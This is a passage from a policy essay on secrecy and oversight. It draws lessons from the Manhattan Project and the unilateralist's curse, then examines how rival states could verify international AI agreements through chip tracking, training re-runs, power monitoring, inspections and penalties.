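Wider knowledge would probably not have stopped the United States from using the bomb. Oppenheimer and the rest of the panel knew the technical facts, had the Franck Report and still recommended using the bomb. In a July poll of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory, 15 per cent wanted to use it in whatever way was most effective militarily, and another 46 per cent chose a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. Franck and his colleagues had hoped the public would object, and pointed to polls in which Americans opposed using poison gas against Japan even if it would shorten the war. But in a Gallup poll taken in August 1945, 85 per cent approved of the atomic bombings. The respondents had just heard that the war was ending and knew little about the victims, so the poll can't show what they would have said beforehand.

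The choice of target and the timing were easier to change. Stimson's objection was enough to save Kyoto, and nobody of his rank made a similar case for Hiroshima. On 10 August Groves reported that another bomb would soon be ready. Truman, who by then knew much more about what the first two had done, ordered that it not be dropped without his express authority. If a petition had reached him in July, he might have asked about civilians earlier or reconsidered the surrender terms.

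The strongest case concerns international control. The State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. The committee behind it began work in January 1946, nearly seven months after the Franck Report called for such a study. An earlier start would have let American officials discuss control before the bombings alarmed other governments. That effort might still have failed, because Stalin already knew about the project from his spies and had a small programme of his own.

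### Consent and correction

People can't object to a plan they have never heard of. American legislators had a constitutional right to control spending on the atomic bomb, and their voters would have to live with the arms race that Franck predicted, but secrecy denied most of them a say. Japanese civilians would have had no say even without secrecy, since no country at war consults the enemy's population. A secret attempt to build superintelligence could put people in every country at risk, and most of them would have no representative with any claim to a briefing.

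Secrecy also makes errors harder to correct. Truman apparently believed that Hiroshima was a military target. Few people knew enough to correct him, and hardly any of them could speak to him directly. The bomb's cost overrun is weaker evidence. Bush told Roosevelt that it would cost $400 million, and it cost about $2 billion, but Wellerstein cites a claim that open defence projects often overrun by similar factors. Secrecy can even hinder a later investigation. Smyth notes that project officials often left plutonium, and sometimes the bomb itself, out of their written records, so the records don't always show what they were thinking.

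### When one optimistic group is enough

Sometimes several groups could each take the same risky step, such as publishing a dangerous method or switching on a powerful system. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that one of them is then too likely to take it, even if every group wants only the common good. The most optimistic group determines whether the step is taken, and that group has often overestimated the benefits.

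In their model, an action has a true value, V, that nobody knows. Each group's estimate is V plus a random error, and it acts if the estimate is above zero. Suppose V is −1, so the action is harmful, and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A group acts wrongly if its error is greater than 1:

p = 1 − Φ(1) = 1 − 0.84 = 0.16, or 16 per cent.

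Here Φ(1) is the share of a bell curve that lies below one standard deviation above the mean. If N groups judge independently, the chance that at least one acts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>.

With five groups, that probability is 1 − 0.84<sup>5</sup>, or 58 per cent. With ten it is 82 per cent, although no group is more careless than before.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that something like this happened in 1939. Joseph Rotblat noticed that uranium could sustain a chain reaction and at first told nobody, as others may also have done. When war broke out, he decided that the danger of a German bomb outweighed the risk of sharing the idea, so he told colleagues, which by this account started the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

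The unilateralist's curse supports secrecy if a single group has the dangerous knowledge and can keep it, because the chance of a mistake then stays at 16 per cent. But if five hidden programmes have it, each may think it is the only one, and the chance that at least one of them makes the mistake is 58 per cent, which counts against secrecy.

### When sharing estimates helps

The groups can do much better if they pool their judgement before anyone acts. The table compares different rules for five groups considering the same harmful action.

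| Rule | Independent errors | All five make the same error |
|---|---|---|
| Any group may act alone | 58% | 16% |
| One chosen group decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 16% |
| Act on the average estimate | 1% | 16% |

Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel out. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the average of five has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45. The average would have to be wrong by more than twice that amount to make this action look good.

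The last column shows when sharing doesn't help. Five groups that rely on the same faulty intelligence report, or trained under the same professor, may all be wrong in the same way, and comparing notes will only make them more confident. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of their estimates misleads them about 10 per cent of the time. A useful reviewer therefore needs different evidence, and a secret programme has trouble finding such a person because it recruits people with similar views and gives them the same briefings.

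Sharing can fail for other reasons. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the groups may not know about one another, that people often still disagree after hearing all the evidence, and that sharing the information may itself be dangerous.

Groups that can't communicate can each be more cautious instead. Suppose harmful and beneficial actions are equally common, and their true values follow the same bell curve as the errors in the groups' estimates. Four groups then do best if each acts only when its own estimate exceeds 1. This lowers the chance that at least one goes ahead with the harmful action from 50 to 9 per cent. An action with a true value of +1 would still happen 94 per cent of the time, so the groups lose little by being cautious here. But each group has to guess how many others there are, which is hard if they are all hiding.

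Giving everyone a veto would not solve the problem, because a single group could then block a worthwhile action by mistake. By the same arithmetic, if an action has a value of +1 and each of five groups can veto it, at least one will wrongly do so 58 per cent of the time.

The main objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most officials with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have sided with Ellsberg. They also admit that history may not support more conformity, a point that *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up.

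That second reply is persuasive for whistleblowers, who usually believe the wrong people are making the decision. They can also report to an inspector instead of a newspaper, which makes a mistaken report easier to undo.

### The case for secrecy

Nobody can take back a dangerous method after publishing it. The Smyth Report withheld the most sensitive details, but Soviet engineers still found it useful. Even Franck and colleagues argued that if an agreement on nuclear weapons was impossible, the United States should delay revealing the bomb, so that its rivals would join the race reluctantly and "on the basis of guesswork".

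Nick Bostrom makes a related argument about AI in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expects openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term. Later, he argues, sharing source code, scientific results and perhaps information about capabilities could bring the leading developers closer together, and a leader with a small advantage would risk losing it by slowing down for safety. He thinks openness about safety methods and goals is much more likely to be good. This fits the race models, in which the effect of information depends on what the rivals learn.

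Negotiators need privacy too. President Kennedy helped end the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 by secretly promising to remove American missiles from Turkey, a concession he might not have been able to make in public. But the secrecy also misled many Americans, who believed for years that the Soviet Union had backed down under pressure and got nothing important in return.

Bush's fear of leaks from Congress had some basis. Wellerstein cites a biography that says Truman, as a senator, told a constituent about the project. Sam Rayburn, the speaker of the House, recalled catching one of the briefed congressmen with a reporter and persuading the reporter not to publish. Neither leak did much harm, but physicists the project trusted gave the Soviet Union the design of the bomb. Keeping legislators out therefore did little to protect the most valuable secrets.

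### Cleared committees

A legislature can let a few members see secret work on behalf of the rest. In 1946 Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and the law required the civilian agency in charge of nuclear work to keep it fully informed. The committee had the knowledge and power that Engel had lacked. But critics came to see it as a promoter of the nuclear industry, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

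Access to secret information is of limited use to members of Congress who can't consult anyone about it. After 2001 the White House told only a few congressional leaders about a secret warrantless surveillance programme. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice-President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that without staff or legal advice he could not properly evaluate what he had heard. The programme continued, and the public learnt of it from The New York Times in 2005. At least one senator had been in a similar position in 1944, when he was ordered not to tell his staff where he was going.

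Committees oversee secret programmes better when they have staff and access to documents. The Senate Intelligence Committee's staff reviewed about six million pages of records on the CIA's interrogation of terrorism suspects. Their summary, published in 2014, concluded that the agency had given inaccurate accounts of how well its methods worked. The CIA disputed parts of this. The investigation could correct the record, but it came too late to affect the programme because most of the committee's members had learnt of the methods only in 2006, four years after the agency began using them.

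Edmondson told Statecraft that senior members of today's national security committees tend to keep secrets, while members who feel they were told too little in a briefing are more inclined to talk. Fuller briefings might therefore reduce leaks.

### Independent inspectors

Inspectors can be more independent than legislators, who may have supported a programme for years. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US agency whose members have security clearance, examined the National Security Agency's bulk collection of telephone records. In January 2014 it reported finding no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Officials had defended the programme as valuable, and judges on a secret court had repeatedly approved it. Congress ended the bulk collection the next year.

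The board could test the officials' claims against actual cases, and a reviewer of classified AI tests would need to do the same. But the board began investigating only after Edward Snowden had leaked the programme's existence. Inspectors need the right to be told about new programmes as well as the right to examine those they know about.

### Delayed publication

Researchers can hold back a result for a time and still get credit for it. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues sent a paper on the discovery of plutonium to the *Physical Review* in January 1941. The journal printed it in 1946 with the original date, which preserved their claim to the discovery. This arrangement depended on journals and laboratories cooperating during a war.

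Biologists managed a similar pause in peacetime. In 1974 a large group of American researchers agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause lasted until they met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed on safety guidelines. Bostrom and colleagues give this as an example of escaping the unilateralist's curse, because nobody went ahead alone.

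Delaying publication is less useful if the delay starts late. In December 2011 a US advisory board asked two teams to leave details out of papers on making bird flu spread between ferrets. One team had already presented its main result at a conference. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in full by June.

The delay must also end before the decisions it conceals become irreversible. The Smyth Report came out only days after the bombings, which was quick for such a large secret but too late for anyone who wanted to argue about using the bomb. A fixed review date would not have solved this, because nobody knew in 1942 when the bomb would be ready. Officials could instead tie disclosure to the decision, by requiring a cleared committee with its own scientists to hear both sides before anyone uses a new weapon or system.

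## What would rival states have to reveal to show they are hiding nothing?

A secret briefing may satisfy a country's own legislators, but a rival government will want evidence it can check for itself. Each state would have to show where its large data centres are, how many AI chips they hold and what the chips are doing. It might still be able to keep its models, data and code secret, because inspectors could test them on sealed computers that release only a verdict. Engineers have built some parts of such a system, but nobody has built a complete one.

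Even a complete verification system could not prove that a state is hiding nothing. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, that a state can easily prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but will struggle to prove that it has no secret team. Inspectors can reduce the doubt by accounting for something finite, such as AI chips. If they trace 950,000 of a country's million chips, any hidden work must run on the other 50,000.

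### Following one declared training run

Suppose a company declares a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would take about 18 days at the speed assumed earlier. Its government has agreed to let a rival state check all runs of this size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* breaks the inspectors' job into four claims that they must confirm:

- the company really did the work it declared;
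- the model, data and code obey the rules;
- the declared data centre did no other large AI work;
- the country has no other large clusters that it has not declared.

A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of false declarations but only 30 per cent of hidden clusters, a careful violator would build a hidden cluster and face a 30 per cent chance of detection. Satellites, chip records and informants are the main ways to find such clusters. The other checks take place at the declared site.

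Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* set out the basic approach, which is to track chips from the factory, have them log their activity, and re-run parts of the declared training to see whether the results match. Later designs add more sensors and more ways to protect the host's secrets.

Inspectors would start with the chips. They could compare the serial numbers of a random sample with a register and check the building against its plans for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. Tamper-evident cameras would then show whether anyone moved the equipment. Inspectors could also use the inventory to estimate how much computing the site can do. Over 30 days, 100,000 H100-equivalents perform about 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at the same speed. The declared run used 10<sup>26</sup> of that, so the company must account for the other 0.7 × 10<sup>26</sup>, perhaps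 with records of serving customers.

The company would also keep the training code, the data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. It could keep these files private at first and give the inspectors only a cryptographic commitment to each one, a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. If the company later altered a file, it would no longer match its string, and the inspectors could detect the change when they checked the file.

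To test the records, inspectors would pick some stretches of training at random. A trusted computer would load the checkpoint from the start of each stretch, repeat the training and compare the result with the next checkpoint. The two should be nearly the same. If a share *f* of the stretches is false and inspectors re-run *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false stretch is about:

1 − (1 − f)<sup>k</sup>.

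If a tenth of the record is false, inspectors who re-run 20 stretches of it have an 88 per cent chance of catching the fraud. If a hundredth is false, the chance falls to 18 per cent, and they would need to re-run about 300 stretches to raise it to 95 per cent.

Re-running samples of a run can take a lot of computing. If the run has 1,000 stretches, repeating 20 of them takes 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or 35 days on 1,000 H100-equivalents. Repeating 300 would take about 17 months. This method is therefore much better at catching large frauds than small ones. A state could also fabricate records that pass a simple re-run, so inspectors would need further tests.

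Both sides must trust the computer that does the re-running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a small "trusted cluster" that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply and operate the machines, so they would know nobody had rigged them. The host would control the doors and every outside connection, so it would know only a short answer could leave. Harack and colleagues propose a larger version, a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and secure together.

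### Looking for work that nobody declared

Re-running a sample can confirm the declared training, but it can't show what else the chips did. Network taps, devices that record a sample of the data passing between chips or servers, might reveal traffic that the declared work does not explain. To give taps access to all the traffic, engineers would have to redesign hardware right next to the chips. Taps further away would miss some of it. Encrypted traffic would be of little use unless the host shared the key.

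Power meters are simpler. If a site uses more electricity than its declared work needs, or a declared job takes suspiciously long, the chips may also be doing something else. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested whether a single meter for a whole facility could distinguish training from inference (using a finished model to answer requests). In a typical large training run, power rises while the chips calculate and falls while they exchange results, about once a second. This rhythm drifts as equipment heats up or slows down, so they tracked it with a method also used in sonar and searches for gravitational waves.

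When the operator did not try to hide training runs, the method detected at least 96 per cent of them, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The meter needed to take only two readings a second. In small training tests, trying to evade the detector took about two to four times as much compute, and a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs.

Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data in which one job took 90 per cent of the power for AI work, so the result may not apply to a site that divides its chips among many customers. The meter identifies training by the rhythm of its power use, so other machinery with a similar rhythm can set it off. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is also high for continuous monitoring. A meter that judged each of a day's 288 five-minute periods separately would wrongly flag an honest site about three times a day. Kimpson and colleagues'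 full-day test has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, so inspectors who used it every day at 100 honest sites could expect about 37 false alarms a year.

People would have to investigate those alarms. An inspector could ask the staff why a job ran slowly, or why a company that sells chatbots spent a billion dollars on weather simulations. Automated tests are better at protecting secrets, but someone has to write them before knowing what the host might do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that AI auditors could eventually combine the advantages of both. An AI auditor could adapt its questions as it went, and the host could watch the inspectors erase its memory afterwards. It is unclear when AI systems will be reliable enough for this.

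### What is ready now

| Check | What the host reveals | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras | Where the site is and how large | Nuclear inspectors use similar methods; no AI treaty does |
| Security features in AI chips | Test results, with the underlying data kept secret | On sale; tried in a British pilot; probably not secure enough between rivals |
| Re-running samples | Code, data and checkpoints, inside a trusted cluster | Published methods; trusted clusters only proposed |
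| Network taps | A sample of traffic between chips or servers | Proposed |
| Power sensor beside a chip | Detailed power use | Tested in research |
| Power meter for a whole site | Total power use | Tested on simulated data |
| Neutral data centre | Encrypted records and test results | Proposed |
| Staff interviews | What employees know | Other treaties already allow them |

The security features in the table are known as confidential computing, which lets two parties put secret information into an agreed program and receive only the result. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions, and the UK's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic for confidential safety tests. But the technology was designed for ordinary customers, not for a government that controls the building housing the chip and may want to break its protection. Researchers and companies found 55 vulnerabilities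 in comparable Intel and AMD technologies in 2024 alone. Replacing 4 million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate sensors avoid much of this problem, since both sides can inspect a simple device more easily than an advanced chip. Harack and colleagues think that engineers could design, build and install such devices with as little as several months of focused work. That may be optimistic, because *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that precise measurements could require a sensor for every chip, or millions in all. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

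Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not reliably verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. For AI in weapons, they expect only limited verification even after five years. Other agreements need less new technology. States could already verify a joint project in which they pool money and chips, for example, because a shared institution would let each state see how the project was using them.

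### When reassurance exposes secrets

Even with better devices, each government would still have to decide how much to show. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why rivals often fail to agree on limits that would benefit both. Each needs enough access to see that the other is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a later crisis. Sometimes one state needs more access to be reassured than the other can safely give.

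To check the size of a training run at a company's data centre, inspectors might ask how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what data passes between them. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that the answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

According to Harack and colleagues, the danger of revealing information depends on how sensitive it is, how much of it is irrelevant to the agreement and how much the rival already knows. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learnt about his security services to attack his regime. But if a rival's spies have already discovered everything an inspection would reveal, allowing it gives nothing away. A rival's good intelligence can therefore make cooperation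 easier, although it can also make it more dangerous.

Some technologies are easier to inspect than others. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley discusses, compare missiles in fixed silos with biotechnology. Silos are large and have little civilian use, so inspectors can count them by satellite without seeing inside a factory. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector may have to see a company's trade secrets to find out which. This helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, though Daley notes that disputes over export controls and defensive research also blocked one. Harack and colleagues add that some major powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them.

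A large AI cluster is an industrial site that uses a lot of electricity, but the same chips can serve customers, analyse intelligence and train a forbidden model. Counting the chips is more like counting silos, while finding out what the chips are used for is more like inspecting the fermenter.

Even a site's location can be sensitive if a rival might attack it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because attacking a nuclear base risked nuclear war, whereas a government might hope to get away with sabotaging a data centre. Harack and colleagues advise states to build AI facilities away from secret military equipment, so that future inspectors see less that is unrelated to the agreement.

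### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so a complete ban would need some inspections on the ground. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. They never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

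Scientists could estimate how many tests a violator would need, but whether three inspections a year were enough also depended on how much risk politicians would accept. In an invented example, one of each year's ten unexplained tremors is a secret test. Inspectors who visit three at random have a 30 per cent chance of choosing the test, and those who visit seven have a 70 per cent chance. If the violator needs one test a year for five years, the chance of catching at least one rises to 83 per cent with three visits a year and 99.8 per cent with seven. Three might therefore be enough to stop a long programme but not a single test.

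Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to show how politicians used this uncertainty. Opponents of a complete ban pointed out that a state might be able to muffle an underground explosion, though nobody knew how practical this was. They assumed that it would be fairly easy and treated any remaining chance of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what would happen to a state that was caught.

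Negotiators on AI would likewise have to decide how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to detect, how reliably and how quickly. No standard could rule out every violation. When the US secretary of state, George Shultz, defended a missile treaty in 1988, he said there was no such thing as "absolute, 100 percent verification" but that the treaty's checks were good enough.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

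Better technology seems likely to help, since inspectors can learn more while seeing less. Daley argues that it can also have the opposite effect, through a cycle:

1. The host worries that inspectors will discover its secrets, so it limits the data it provides.
2. With less data, the inspectors are less certain that it is complying.
3. Better analysis makes up for some of the missing data, but it also extracts more secrets from the data the inspectors have.
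4. Opponents of the agreement point to the remaining doubt and demand a stricter standard.
5. The stricter standard requires more access, which worries the host even more.

Suppose inspectors need at least 40 power and network records a day to be confident, while the host thinks it can safely release up to 60. Both would accept any number from 40 to 60. New software then lets the inspectors reach the same confidence with 20 records. If the software doesn't expose any more secrets, the acceptable range widens to 20 to 60. But if it also extracts as much secret information from 10 records as inspectors used to get from 60, the host will release no more than 10, and the two sides can't agree on a number.

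In this example, agreement becomes impossible only if the software improves spying more than one and a half times as much as it improves checking. If each becomes twice as effective, the inspectors need 20 records and the host can release 30, so a deal is still possible, but within a narrower range. Daley is right that better monitoring can reduce the room for agreement, but whether it does depends on how much it improves spying and checking, and nobody has measured either for AI.

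The historical evidence is mixed. Harack and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles with widening the options for arms control near the end of the Cold War, which contributed to a major treaty in 1987. Nuclear testing fits Daley's account better. A worldwide network detects tests well, but the complete ban it supports, which opened for signature in 1996, has never entered into force. This shows that good monitoring is not enough to bring a treaty into effect, though it doesn't show that better monitoring made agreement harder.

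Daley also worries about AI because governments can keep old data. A host may be willing to release records that today's software can't interpret, but it must also consider what better software could find in them ten years later. Deleting the records after each check would reduce this danger if the host could confirm that the inspectors had done so.

### Daley's remedies

Daley's main proposal is a requirement he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the host should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. In the example of the daily records, this would improve checking more than spying. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would work against a hostile state. Filterability also can't stop intelligence agencies from combining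 the inspectors' findings with other information.

Daley also wants experts to test claims that a state could evade the checks. They would agree in advance on what kind of violator to consider, have others repeat the tests and publish how uncertain the results were. A panel that both governments trusted would examine the most sensitive methods in private. A politician who demanded more access would then have to cite a tested weakness, not just a theoretical one. He accepts that this would fail if the governments did not trust the panel.

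The technical work should start before governments fix their positions. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring system. AI is changing too fast for that timetable, so Daley suggests short rounds of tests, perhaps beginning with separate national exercises or unofficial meetings. The tests would be useful even without a treaty, because they would show what each method can detect and what information it exposes.

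### Where draft agreements put the limit

How much access inspectors need depends partly on what an agreement forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten compared four drafts with figures, all from 2025. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues. The others are *Building the Pause Button*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues; *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues; and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre.

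| Draft | Ban training above | License or monitor above | Time for 10,000 H100-equivalents to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 2 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | No figure | 18 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 5 years |
| Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 5 years |

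A low limit requires much more precise measurement than a high one. If power meters at the company's data centre had an error of 5 per cent, they could miss about 8.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 30 days. That is more than eight times the strictest limit but less than a hundredth of the most generous one, so the meters could be good enough for a treaty that set the generous limit but useless for one that set the strictest.

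Three of the drafts also regulate small clusters. Scher and colleagues would monitor any cluster at least as powerful as 16 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, a cluster of 16 would take about three years to reach the amount of training compute they would ban. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence from 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second (roughly 50 H100-equivalents), and Aguirre from 10<sup>18</sup> (roughly 500). Clusters this small are very hard to find from outside, so inspectors would depend on honest declarations and good chip records.

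The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, defends the low limits as a way to catch new methods before anyone can use them at scale. Above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, developers would have to submit all their code for the kind of review Scher proposes. People could keep using today's AI models. Aguirre's draft and *A Narrow Path* would ban far fewer training runs, but they would permit much larger ones than those behind the most powerful systems of 2024.

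Any fixed limit on the size of training runs would become less useful as algorithms improve. A model can also gain new abilities after training if users give it more compute to work through a problem. Daley therefore treats the size of a training run as a warning sign, not a measure of danger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also casts doubt on whether states could enforce a fixed limit forever. It suggests using verification to learn about new capabilities early and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

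MIRI admits that some chips would escape monitoring. One of its researchers guesses the number at between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, though it should shrink as old chips fail. This range is too wide to be very reassuring. A group with 500,000 could complete a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in about five weeks, whereas a group with 10,000 would need about five years.

### Inspections at short notice

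Inspectors may need to visit a site that is not on any list. Six of the eight AI proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would allow this through challenge inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention also permits challenge inspections, but no state has ever requested one under it.

Nobody has used the power to demand a sudden inspection, and it is hard to know what to conclude from that. The power may have deterred violations, since a state that built a secret plant would have to worry about a visit. But governments may also avoid demanding an inspection because it amounts to a public accusation. The accuser would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and it might also expose the source of its information or face a similar demand in return.

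A yearly quota of inspections would make a visit seem less like an accusation. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections each a year, so either could visit a site without claiming that anything was wrong there. Those inspections covered only sites that had to be declared under the treaty. A quota for suspected sites would be harder to negotiate, as the 1963 talks showed, but even a small one could be useful. In the earlier example of a satellite search, eight or nine suspected sites remained after two tests, and about 42 per cent of them were hidden facilities. Inspectors would find an average of 1.3 hidden facilities in three visits and 2.9 in seven.

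Inspectors must also get in soon enough to find any evidence. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host gets at least 12 hours' notice and can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. It can also protect secrets unrelated to the treaty, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show in other ways that it is complying. A host would struggle to empty a large data centre in five days without anyone noticing, but digital records might not survive that long. An AI treaty would therefore need shorter deadlines for records than for buildings, or commitments the operator made before anyone requested a visit.

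Governments would also have to decide who sends the inspectors. A host country may trust an international body more than a rival's officials, but the body would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence a major power gathers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a compromise in which a national inspection office hires citizens of other countries to interview staff.

### What should happen after a violation?

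A suspicious reading might have an innocent explanation, so inspectors need responses that stop well short of punishment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that they first ask for clarification. If the answer is unconvincing, they could investigate further, demand closer monitoring of the site or require the operator to pause the cluster. Partial penalties would come only after that. This approach would limit what honest operators lose from a false alarm while giving a dishonest one less time to finish its work.

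A clear and serious violation calls for a stronger response. The other party could stop complying too, impose sanctions, restrict chip exports or withdraw shared benefits such as access to AI systems. Daley suggests more frequent inspections or suspending access to each other's markets, and thinks the parties should agree on the consequences in advance. He also points out that once a developer has trained and copied a forbidden model, inspecting the data centre can't undo the violation. Checks therefore need to run during training, with a quick way to settle disputes.

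MIRI goes much further. It expects leaders who believe that superintelligence could kill everyone to start with diplomacy and sanctions, but to be willing to destroy another state's AI infrastructure if those fail. It calls this "verification at gunpoint". The threat might persuade a state to accept inspections it would otherwise refuse. But it would also make mistakes far more harmful, and a government might doubt that its rival would risk a war over an ambiguous reading.

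A milder penalty can deter more if it is more likely to follow. Suppose a violation would be worth 10 to a government and the chance of detection is 80 per cent. A trade penalty that costs 20 and follows 90 per cent of detected violations has an expected cost of:

0.8 × 0.9 × 20 = 14.4.

That is enough to make the violation a bad bet. An attack that costs 100 but follows only 5 per cent of detected violations has an expected cost of:

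0.8 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.

These figures are invented, and a government that expected superintelligence to bring it lasting dominance might value success at far more than 10. MIRI worries about this case, and trade penalties would probably not be enough to deter such a government.

Responsibility can also be unclear. A company might break the rules without its government's knowledge, or a customer might mislead the cloud company whose chips it rents. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes requiring cloud companies and governments to report violations they could reasonably have noticed. Prompt reporting would suggest they were not involved, and silence would count against them. This is a sensible starting point, but a cloud company that was merely careless could look complicit.

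Engineers might design chips that enforce some rules automatically, by refusing to run forbidden work or by stopping without regular permission from the inspectors. Whoever controlled the permissions could disable a rival's AI industry, so several parties would have to approve any shutdown. A simpler option is to switch off the chips and have inspectors confirm that they have no power. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as a reliable last resort for monitored sites, but the owner would lose all legitimate use of the chips.

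### What the United States and China might accept

Daley considers a hypothetical agreement that would be easier to accept than a ban. The United States and China could both continue developing AI, but each would declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them. Each would then be less likely to be surprised and might not need an expensive emergency programme to catch up.

Such an agreement would appeal to both governments only if neither expected a small lead to become permanent. A government that expected to soon gain lasting dominance would have no reason to warn its rival, however much the rival wanted warning. An agreement may therefore be easier to reach while both are unsure who will lead or how much a lead will matter. The agreement would also need the cooperation of other countries that host large numbers of chips, since either side could otherwise rent computing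 power abroad.

Statements of principle are easier to agree on than inspections. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they created no way to check compliance. Chinese and Western scientists also met in Venice that year for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Harack and colleagues cite for its emphasis on the need for verification. Such meetings can't commit governments, but they let experts compare methods before officials have to defend a national position.

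Companies could start testing those methods without waiting for a treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends voluntary pilot projects, after which outside experts would try to find weaknesses. A company could let researchers attach a power meter to a working data centre and compare its readings with the site's own records. The company would reveal little more than its electricity use, and the researchers would learn whether a method that works on simulated data also works on a real site.
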